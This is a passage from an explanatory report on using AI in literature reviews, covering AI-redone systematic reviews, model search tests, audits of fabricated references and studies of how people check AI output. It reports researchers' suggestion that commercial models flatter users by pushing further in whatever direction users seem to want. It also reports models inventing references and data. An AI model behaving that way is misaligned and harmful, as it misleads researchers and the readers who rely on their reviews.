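Abstracts describing the study differ on this point. The one that the library news site infoDOCKET reproduced in 2025, under the title *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, concluded that LLMs could conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The abstract with four phases makes neither claim and describes the human verification. In May 2026, Cao's conference abstract still used the word "superhuman" and stated that otto-SR had done about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days, but did not mention that people had checked the results. Someone who read only that abstract would draw a broader conclusion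 than the study supports.

### An outdated review is not a distorted one

The redone reviews contain 50 more eligible studies than the originals, an increase of 78%. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches ended, in which case adding them updated the reviews rather than correcting a human mistake. The published summary doesn't count updates and corrections separately.

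When AI changes a review's result by adding a trial, the numbers alone don't show which conclusion was distorted, if either. That depends on why the original review lacked the trial. Suppose a team searched in 2022, found nine of the ten walking trials and reported a gain of 6.0 minutes, with no clear evidence of a benefit. AI later adds the tenth trial, which had a gain of 26 minutes, and the result becomes 8.0 minutes and statistically significant. If that trial came out in 2024, the original conclusion was a fair account of the evidence at the time. If it came out in 2019, the original search or screening distorted the conclusion and the AI corrected it. If the trial doesn't meet the eligibility criteria, the AI's conclusion is the distorted one.

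The earlier abstract described the additional studies as "likely missed by the original authors", with a median of two per review. This suggests that otto-SR corrected at least some omissions in the original reviews, but the later version dropped this wording and reports only that otto-SR found nearly twice as many eligible studies.

Adding studies can also make a result significant without anyone having made a mistake. If a review gained 78% more studies of similar size, its confidence interval would become about 25% narrower. An effect 1.5 standard errors from zero would then be 2.0 standard errors away, just enough for significance, even if the estimate had not changed. This could explain the two newly significant results. The result that lost significance is harder to explain by the amount of data alone, because a narrower interval around the same estimate would have made it more significant.

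Three changes in 12 reviews are also too few to give a reliable rate. If these reviews were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

A clearer test would have otto-SR redo each review using only studies available on the original search date, then add newer studies separately. For each disputed study, people who didn't know which team had included it would judge whether it belonged. The researchers would calculate the result both before and after people corrected the AI's output, to show how much the human check contributed.

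Independent tests of competing tools would help too. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe CESAR, a Cochrane project that borrows its design from drug trials. It compares several AI tools with one shared control group and can add or drop tools during the study, which is useful because a model may be out of date before its evaluation is published. The results are also in demand. In a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines, 89% had used some automation tool, but many had abandoned one. The main barrier was not knowing how well the tools worked.

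### What finding 13 of 18 papers would mean

Sollini and colleagues compared six models with a review that their own group had published. It covered a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer and included 18 studies, which the group had selected from 4,362 records. They deliberately gave the models plain instructions, to imitate a team without expertise in writing prompts. These are the results for the search and screening task in April 2025:

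| Model | Correct papers (of 18) | Ineligible papers | Papers that did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT o4-mini-high | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral Le Chat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No database access | – | – |

Two months earlier, the best model had found 8 papers and invented 10. All of these models are now old, so the speed of the change is probably more informative than the scores.

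For data extraction, the models received all 18 papers, and for the write-up they received the tables and figures that people had made. An error in the search therefore couldn't affect the later tasks, so the test was not a true run from question to conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 filled in 93% of the data table correctly, and ChatGPT o4-mini-high 50%. Members of the study team judged none of the drafted reviews satisfactory, but they were comparing the drafts with their own group's article.

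When Sollini and colleagues asked Grok to extract the data, it found their published review online and presented its table. Any test that has AI redo a published review may therefore overstate how well a system with web access would write a new one.

Sollini and colleagues didn't calculate whether a review based on Gemini's 13 papers would have reached a different conclusion, but earlier research on incomplete searches gives some idea. If the 18 studies were of similar size and the five missing ones were a random selection, the confidence interval would be about 18% wider and the expected estimate would be the same. Norman and colleagues' simulated screening missed a similar share of studies, yet the main estimates hardly changed.

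In the test on 60 Cochrane reviews, shortened searches led to the opposite conclusion in 2% of reviews. This is also reassuring, but 2% is only about one review, and the true rate could be as high as 9%. Shortened searches can also weaken a conclusion without reversing it. That may be acceptable for a quick overview, but less so for a guideline panel that needs to know whether the gain exceeds ten minutes.

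These results don't extend to every AI search, because the shortened searches still covered at least one whole database and used queries designed by people. A deep research agent that returns a few dozen papers leaves out much more. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the best agent found about a quarter of the papers that experts had cited. If a search found only a quarter of the trials for a meta-analysis, the confidence interval would double in width even if the missing trials were random. An effect would then remain significant only if it were almost four standard errors from zero in the full evidence.

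Small reviews are at greater risk. The prostate cancer review had 18 studies to repeat the same finding, but many medical questions have only three or four trials.

### When the selection decides the argument

Many literature reviews have no pooled estimate. Their authors select papers that seem important and build an argument from them. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, compared six versions of such a review on how food systems change, a subject they know well:

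| Version | How they produced it |
|---|---|
| A | An LLM selected the papers and wrote the review |
| B | The same LLM wrote the review from papers that the researchers had selected |
| C | The researchers edited version B |
| D, E and F | The researchers tried to improve the review in dialogue with an LLM; E was more critical and F was a toned-down version |

Versions A and B are the most useful comparison because they used the same model, prompt and original collection of 280 papers. Only the selections differed, and they overlapped by just 20%. Version A was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral, while Version B was critical and covered who holds power in food systems. Nobody had asked for either slant, and further changes to the prompt widened the difference.

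Lahlou and colleagues suggest two reasons: language models favour mainstream content because of how they learn from text, and commercial models tend to go along with users, pushing further in whatever direction they seem to want. The first reason fits the evidence that models favour well-known papers. But the researchers also selected more work from outside the dominant Western research community than the AI did, which reflects their own judgement of what matters as much as it corrects the AI's selection.

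It is therefore hard to tell which version, if either, was distorted. Each could summarize its own selection fairly and still misrepresent the 280 papers. A second team of experts might have selected yet another set of papers, and the study can't show how much of the 80% difference is ordinary disagreement between readers. It also covers only one topic, and the researchers knew how each version was produced when they compared them. They didn't run the model several times on the same selection, which would have shown how much its slant varies by chance.

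Still, the comparison shows why results from meta-analyses may be too reassuring for other kinds of review. Ten trials of the same walking programme all estimate the same effect, so losing a few at random seldom changes the answer much. Papers on food policy make different arguments, so if a selection leaves out the critics, their arguments will be missing from the review.

A checker who reads only the finished review would probably not notice, since both versions read well. Lahlou and colleagues found that better prompts could fix most problems, but only if the user knew the field well enough to see them. People usually gain that knowledge by reading the literature, which is the work they hoped to avoid by using AI. Reading the list of rejected papers would take less time and might reveal a slanted selection, but it would not reveal papers that the search had missed.

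## Audits of published references and documented cases

The tests described so far measure how AI performs on tasks researchers set. To find the errors that its users miss, researchers have to examine published papers, where the easiest such error to count is the fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. Two large audits from May 2026 both found that fabricated references have multiplied since 2023, but their estimates of how many there are differ about twentyfold.

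### How to count papers that don't exist

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The team looked up each title in two large databases, allowing for typing errors of up to three characters or roughly a tenth of the title's length. For titles without a match, the team used GPT-4o-mini to set aside news stories and other non-academic works and to correct titles that software had garbled. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

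Some real works still had no match, such as articles in small non-English journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fabricated. They treat the unmatched share in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as the normal error rate and count only the excess above it. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that students also searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each source, and that the share that did not exist was consistent with the estimates.

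The headline figure of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is partly a forecast. The data stop in August, and the team used an exponential curve to project the remaining months. Nearly two-thirds of August's total came from PubMed Central, where they checked one paper in ten and scaled up the result.

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) individually checked references from 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They included only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number. Their program compared each reference with the PubMed record for its number. Automatic filters and Claude 3.5 Haiku then removed mismatches caused by formatting, and the program searched four databases for the remaining references. They classified a reference as an error if the search found the work under a different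 number, and as fabricated if it found no such work.

With so many references, even one false alarm per 100,000 would produce 971, about a quarter of the 4,046 fabricated references that the audit reported. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 are probably not fabrications. If those mistakes are spread evenly over the years, they inflate the low early rate by a larger proportion than the high recent one, and the true rise is steeper than reported. The team did not measure recall, so the number of fabricated references that the audit missed is unknown.

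### Why the two audits disagree

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a third, smaller check, which *Nature* ran with the company Grounded AI. Grounded AI's software screened just over 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found at least one reference to an apparently non-existent work in 65 of them and only genuine references in 22, and could not settle the other 13.

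| What the rate counts | 2023 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers (Topaz and colleagues) | about 4 | 51.3 (last quarter) | 56.9 |
| Papers with at least one (Topaz and colleagues) | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Publications with at least one (Naddaf and Quill) | – | about 1 in 60 | – |
| Share of PubMed Central references (Zhao and colleagues) | – | 0.27% (August) | – |

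The rise from about 4 to about 57 is in references, not papers. One paper can contain several, so the share of papers affected is lower, at 1 in 277, or 36 per 10,000.

Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references for PubMed Central in August 2025. At the *Lancet* audit's average of about 66,000 papers a month, that would be roughly 1,200 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with the 51.3 per 10,000 that the *Lancet* audit found a few months later.

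The main reason for the gap is probably that the *Lancet* audit covered only references with a PubMed number. An invented paper doesn't have one, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if a person or a program had attached another paper's number. Fabricated references do sometimes carry a real paper's identifier. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote literature reviews and supplied a DOI (an article's permanent identifier) for 33 fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. But most fabricated references are probably among the 28.5 million that the *Lancet* audit left out. If about 1% of those were fabricated, the gap would close.

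The two audits also use different definitions. An LLM may reword a real paper's title so heavily that title matching fails. Zhao and colleagues could count that reference as part of the excess, whereas Topaz and colleagues would call it a reference error if they identified the original. I'd treat the *Lancet* rate as a minimum, and trust both audits more on the direction of the trend than on its level.

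### Where they cluster and whom they credit

Fabricated references are most common where researchers have adopted AI fastest. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in computer science and the social sciences. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate rose with the estimated use of LLMs in abstracts (correlation 0.44). Small teams and solo authors had higher rates than large teams.

Papers that cite fabricated works also tend to have last authors who are newer to publishing. Before 2023, these authors had published 73% fewer papers than their counterparts on comparable papers on SSRN, 62% fewer on arXiv and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025, the gap in publishing rate had largely closed.

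Most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references. The share was 91% in the *Lancet* audit, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

Review articles are more likely than other papers to contain fabricated references. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, gave rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 for other papers in an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"). The interview describes these as counts of references, but they fit the audit's totals only as counts of affected papers. Topaz pointed out that reviews have longer reference lists and that their authors are especially likely to use AI. Length alone could explain the gap. If every reference were equally likely to be fabricated, a list 57% longer would produce about 57% more affected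 papers.

Many of the authors named in fabricated references don't seem to exist. Those whom Zhao and colleagues could match to a real person had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. The genuine references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. For a literature review, the skew in genuine references is more worrying, because it can slant the conclusion and a search for missing titles won't reveal it.

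### Which check was missing

On 6 July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), report from the retraction notice that the authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and had submitted the result without checking it. Most of the dozen or so references can't be found in public databases. Looking up each number in PubMed would have exposed the problem within minutes, but neither the authors nor the journal did so before publication. (The notice also objected to an AI-generated figure.)

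In the interview with 林, Topaz describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary and checking every reference, knowing that such tools invent them. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned one reference, which turned out to be a fabrication that the chatbot had inserted. Topaz doesn't say whether it appeared before or after the check. If it appeared afterwards, the check came too early to catch it. A team that lets AI edit a draft should check the references again after the last edit.

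The consulting firm KPMG, which had a rule about checking sources, published a report on AI agents in October 2025 that described projects at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four organizations disputed the claims, and the *Financial Times* verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. Some of the other 40 may be based on real sources, because many were loose paraphrases.

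KPMG has removed the report. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* said the firm expects its people to validate content and verify sources. Evidently they skipped that step or did it badly. Confirming that each source existed would not have been enough, because the case studies were wrong. Somebody needed to compare them with the sources or ask the organisations.

Editors and peer reviewers keep some fabricated references out of journals, mostly by rejecting the whole manuscript. Naddaf and Quill spoke to one journal editor who rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fabricated references. If a journal accepts a paper, its fabricated references usually stay in. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. On arXiv,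 where moderators don't routinely audit reference lists, 78.8% of fabricated references got through moderation.

At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. However, many of these papers were only months old, and some publishers may not have known about the problem.

### What a fabricated reference proves

A fabricated reference proves that a check was missing, failed or came too early. That is a reason to trust the rest of the paper less, but the conclusion may still be right. The references in the *PNAS* paper started as PubMed numbers, so they were probably real papers whose details the tool then garbled. Naddaf and Quill describe an article in the *International Dental Journal* that contained a corrupted reference to a real preprint. The journal corrected the reference, and a co-author said the error had not affected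 the conclusions. Topaz cites a much worse case, a 2025 paper in a cancer journal that had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

Whether an invented reference distorts a review's conclusions depends on how the review uses it. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue that citations function as data in some papers, including reviews. If the review of ten walking trials cites an invented survey for the claim that insomnia is common in old age, the pooled gain is still 8.0 minutes. But if an AI system adds an invented eleventh trial with a gain of 30 minutes and the usual standard error, the estimate becomes 10.0 minutes (4.1 to 15.9), and the guideline panel recommends the programme.

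Neither audit separates these two situations, which is one of Hosseini's objections to the *Lancet* letter, so we can't tell from them how many conclusions are wrong. People also disagree about whether the remedy should depend on this distinction. Retraction Watch reports that Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, want every paper with a fabricated reference retracted, because authors are responsible for the entire content. Topaz would correct papers in which one or two such references are incidental. Retracting every paper might make authors more careful, but it would also remove some sound findings that future reviews need.

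The audits also can't prove that AI caused the whole rise. Topaz and colleagues list other possible causes, including paper mills (businesses that produce fake papers or sell authorship), and Topaz has mentioned changes in which journals PubMed indexes. But paper mills can use LLMs too, and indexing changes can't explain why the rate also rose on three preprint servers. Given this and the link to AI-written abstracts, AI is the most likely main cause.

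According to a late November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), fabricated references "may be a thing of the past", but neither audit has data recent enough to test this.

Neither audit covers real papers cited for claims they do not support. Zhao and colleagues consider this the more common problem, and the low citation recall of the deep research systems that Hirsch and colleagues traced also suggests this. People make citation errors too. In the interview with 林, Topaz mentions a systematic review that found errors of various kinds in about a quarter of the references in medical papers.

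### How they could mislead later reviews

A non-existent trial can't easily enter a properly conducted systematic review, because reviewers need the full text to judge eligibility and extract data. Narrative reviews lack this protection, since a writer may copy a reference and the claim attached to it from an earlier paper without opening the source.

Someone who searches Google Scholar for a fabricated title may find an entry and conclude that the work exists. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a steep increase from 2024 in entries of this kind that match no known publication. The audit therefore accepted such an entry only if it had at least three citations. Review authors can check more simply by opening the paper.

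Real papers that rely on fabricated references pose the more serious risk. Such a paper has a database record and a full text, so a later review can include it in good faith and repeat an unsupported claim. Topaz worries that such claims could pass from reviews into clinical guidelines, but the audit did not trace any into a guideline.

*Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified 17 systematic reviews that had each cited paper-mill articles at least three times, including one that cited 13 retracted articles. The US government cited another of the 17 in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attacks. The rule may well be sound, since we can infer little about the rest of its evidence from a single citation. The paper-mill articles cited in these reviews exist, so a program that only checks whether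 cited titles exist would have passed them all.

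## Studies of people checking AI output

Many of the fabricated references that have reached print would have been caught if somebody had looked them up. Official guidance on AI in reviews relies on people to make such checks, so it matters how well they do it. Reviewers assigned to check AI output seem to do it about as well as they check each other, but people mostly don't check when it is optional.

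### One person checking a model's data

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest field test, run inside six ongoing systematic reviews on topics such as hospital infections, bereavement care and tobacco use among teenagers. For each of 63 studies, one group of reviewers extracted the data without AI. In the other group, Claude filled in the table and a person verified it. The studies supplied 9,341 data items.

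Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a set of slides on the study, breaks the errors down by type:

| Share of all data items | Claude plus one human checker | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data assigned to the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
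| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

In both groups, about six in ten errors were omissions, as in most tests of AI extraction without a checker. The people checking Claude missed roughly 75 fabricated values, but the humans-only tables also contained about 47.

The study defined a major error as one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected it. The two groups had nearly the same rate of major errors, with a difference of 0.2 percentage points, or about 19 items. With an average of 148 items per study, both methods left about four major errors in each study. The count doesn't measure how many of these errors would have changed a review's result.

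The AI-assisted group took a median of 84 minutes per study, compared with 125 without AI. The difference varied widely between reviews. In the tobacco review, the median fell from 113 minutes to 45 with AI, but in a review of nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery it rose from 60 to 85. Gartlehner and colleagues also found it hard to track people's time consistently.

### What the blinded comparison adds

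Adjudicators compared the two tables without knowing which had involved AI. Where the tables differed, the adjudicators checked the paper and could decide that the humans were wrong, so Claude lost no points for correcting a human error.

Such blinding takes some care, because model output has recognisable features. The protocol for a similar study, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), has the checker delete telltale remarks, such as a note that the median age is given because the mean was unavailable.

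Any mistakes that both groups made would have gone unnoticed among the 77.2% of items on which they agreed, so the true error rates are probably somewhat higher than 9% and 11%. The comparison between the groups is still fair.

The 2-point advantage for AI is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest (8.4% to 9.6% with AI, 10.4% to 11.7% without). The intervals treat the 9,341 items as independent, but one misread table can cause errors in many items from the same study.

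A bigger gap is that no group used Claude's tables unchecked, so we can't tell how many errors the checkers removed. In an earlier test that Gartlehner describes, Claude alone made only 6 errors in 160 items (16 from each of ten trials), one of which was inventing data for a whole treatment group. That test was probably easier than a live review.

The models are also old. The reviewers used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released between November 2023 and June 2024. The 2026 protocol plans the same kind of comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials but has no results yet. A better model should leave fewer errors for the checker to find, but it may also make the checker less watchful, so testing the model alone wouldn't show how well the two perform together.

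### How many errors a second person removes

A randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students suggests that each checker catches less than the 70% of errors assumed in the earlier calculation. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the students extract results from ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments, and then put the data through a round of double-checking.

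The trial's preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), reports that a second check reduced the error rate from 64.65% to 44.88% for the drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for the others. This removed about a third of the errors. At that rate, a table with 10% wrong values would still have about 6.7% wrong after checking.

These rates measure something different from the much lower 11% in the field test. They appear to count whole trials, so one wrong number makes a trial count as wrong. The participants were also students rather than professional reviewers.

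Gartlehner's slides give ranges from several studies, including this trial:

| Method | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| One person extracts | 34–36% |
| One person extracts, another verifies | 16–24% |
| Two people extract independently | 14–16% |

Verification seems to remove between a third and a half of the errors, and independent extraction a little more than half. The studies counted errors in different ways, so the ranking of these two checks is more reliable than the exact figures.

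A direct comparison of the two methods on 30 trials also favoured independent extraction. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a 2017 review, reports that two independent extractors made significantly fewer errors than an extractor and a verifier, though they took 49 minutes longer on average. But the pooled estimates barely differed in the six meta-analyses that used the data. Six is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the rechecked meta-analyses in ecology, where data errors were far more common than changed conclusions.

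The review *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions* used GPT-5 for data extraction, and human checking led to minor amendments for 43 of 76 publications.

### Do people check when nobody makes them?

All of these people knew that their task was to verify a table, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer is not obliged to check it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and judge their accuracy. The researchers did not mention the references to the students, but recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on them.

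Hovering and clicking rates stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Yet the students usually rated the answers above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references.

The study had only twelve students, and they could partly answer some of the questions from general knowledge, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. A low click rate also does not always mean carelessness. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if 12% is the share of references opened, the students opened about one per answer. One well-chosen source may be enough for a question about leaves, but not for a review with a claim in every sentence. The systems date from July 2025, and newer interfaces may present sources differently.

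Researchers report similar habits in their own work. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, received 94 valid responses to a survey of researchers:

| Admission | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copy reference entries without checking them | 39 of 94 | 41.5% |
| Cite papers that AI suggested without reading them | 13 of 75 AI users | 17.3% |
| Do not check references thoroughly as a reviewer | 23 of 30 reviewers | 76.7% |

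The last figure is the most striking and the least certain. The 30 reviewers weren't a random sample, since some answered a link on social media, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. On the other hand, people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and Xu and colleagues note that 86.7% claimed to verify references.

Most respondents get their reference entries from Google Scholar, so an unchecked entry will usually be for a real paper, perhaps with a wrong year or a misspelt name. The 41.5% are therefore taking a much smaller risk than the 17.3% who cite AI's suggestions without reading them.

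Copying can spread an invalid reference from paper to paper. When Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from conferences on AI and computer security, they found 739 invalid references in 604 papers, with the same invalid reference appearing in up to 16 of them. The share of papers affected rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Even with software flagging suspect references, 16 people took about a month to check 2,530 of them, of which 29% proved invalid.

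Lack of time is also the main reason reviewers give for not checking. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, surveyed 203 researchers who had reviewed papers and had recently published at one of two large computing conferences. They found that 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle, 63.1% had trouble finding the exact statement in the cited source, and 40.4% couldn't always access the source.

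Fewer than 5% of the people invited to the survey completed it, and those who did may care about citations more than most. The reviewers checked citations for methods more often than citations for background. One of 12 reviewers interviewed separately thought that only three to five citations in a hundred might really matter to a paper. Skipping the rest is sensible if the reviewer can tell which citations matter.

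Fang and colleagues also describe a case from long before LLMs in which human authors changed the scope of a finding when they cited it. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction to narcotic painkillers was rare among hospital patients without a history of addiction. Other papers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

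### When the suggestion is wrong

Even people who check a machine's suggestions may give them too much weight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the clearest experiment on this bias.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for breast cancer risk. Each mammogram came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had only simulated the system. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct so that the system would look credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

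| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these images wrong. The drop may overstate the harm, because the correct suggestions may have helped radiologists reach some of the correct ratings in the middle column.

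AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British specialists read 60 screening examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the missed cancers are closely analogous to missing values, the most common error in data extraction, and to relevant trials that an AI screener has rejected.

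Training in AI may not be enough to prevent people from being misled by its errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training received suggestions from an LLM for six written cases. Doctors whose suggestions had been altered to include serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than doctors who received unaltered suggestions. All the doctors had been trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

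People also sometimes ignore good advice. Fifty doctors solved difficult cases, some with GPT-4 and some without, and the two groups scored about the same (medians of 76% and 74%). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A human checker can therefore improve AI output but can also make it worse, though there was no sign of this in the field test of data extraction.

### How far this carries over to literature reviews

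The size of the effect in the mammography experiment almost certainly doesn't carry over to literature reviews. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical systems, and no patient depended on the ratings. A radiologist also can't look up the right answer, but someone checking a sample size can find it in the paper and easily ignore a wrong suggestion.

Some review tasks are more like reading a mammogram, because checking the AI's answer means redoing much of the original thinking. Examples are rating a trial's risk of bias and judging whether ten studies broadly agree. Sánchez suggests that this difference in how hard answers are to check could explain why AI helps doctors find growths in images but not solve open-ended cases, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. If it is right, human checks should work well for extracted numbers and poorly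 for the judgements that go into the synthesis.

A review team that pilots a tool on a few easy papers and finds no mistakes is in a similar position to the participants who saw ten correct suggestions at the start, and may trust the tool too much afterwards. Piloting it on difficult papers would measure the tool better and help keep its users alert.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert, so these findings are not a reason to prefer unchecked human work. A reviewer who verifies a colleague's table is probably also inclined to agree with it, which may partly explain why independent extraction catches more errors.

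### Passages, explanations and full texts

The information shown beside an AI's answer greatly affects how people check it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recruited 162 members of the public online. Each judged 15 answers about three popular articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and the researchers had made about 30% of them wrong.

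One group could open the whole article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third saw a model's explanation of the answer and couldn't open the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
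| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If a group accepted a share *r* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, its acceptance rate was 0.7*r* + 0.3*w* and its accuracy was 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*). Solving these equations gives *r* and *w*.

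The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in error detection were not. People who read an explanation missed about 60% of the wrong answers. The explanations mainly made people readier to accept an answer as correct, and hardly reduced their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory measures that ability with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as people separate the two kinds of answer better. It comes to about 2.0 for people who read the whole article, 1.9 for those who read passages and 1.8 for those who read explanations.

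Overall accuracy can hide this completely, especially when errors are rarer than in the experiment. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 values, 100 of them wrong, and people behave as they did in the experiment:

| Checker sees | Errors left | Right values rejected | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 26 | 82 | 89% |
| Three passages | 19 | 143 | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 60 | 17 | 92% |

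In this calculation, explanations give the highest accuracy but also leave the most errors. The passages are the better choice for a review, because a wrongly rejected value only has to be checked again, while an accepted error goes into the analysis. The calculation may overstate how well all three methods work, since people could become less watchful when errors are rare.

Irons and colleagues found that the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy for simple answers, such as a place name. For lists and summaries, people given the whole article were significantly more accurate than those given an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those given passages, but that difference could be chance. The questions covered only facts that every article contained, so the study didn't test whether people notice missing data. Three passages about the values in a table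 are unlikely to reveal an outcome that the model left out. To find one, a checker needs the paper and a list of everything the model should have extracted from it.

The explanations in this study were also unhelpful because the model was prompted to justify the answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected anyway. But participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer. Explanations that gave arguments for and against the answer might do less harm. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, and professional reviewers might be harder to persuade.

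Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for practical tasks. Cited sources tended to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes checking easier, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete. Showing the supporting passage would also give reviewers something they want. When Fang and colleagues asked what tools would help, the most common request, from 35.5% of respondents, was for one that locates it.

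### Warnings and deciding first

General warnings are easy to add but do little to make people more careful. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often whether or not they saw a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In another study, drawing attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular falsehoods it had produced.

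Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. In three different kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. For data extraction, a team could write such a warning from the mistakes in its own pilot, for example that the model often leaves out secondary outcomes and confuses standard errors with standard deviations.

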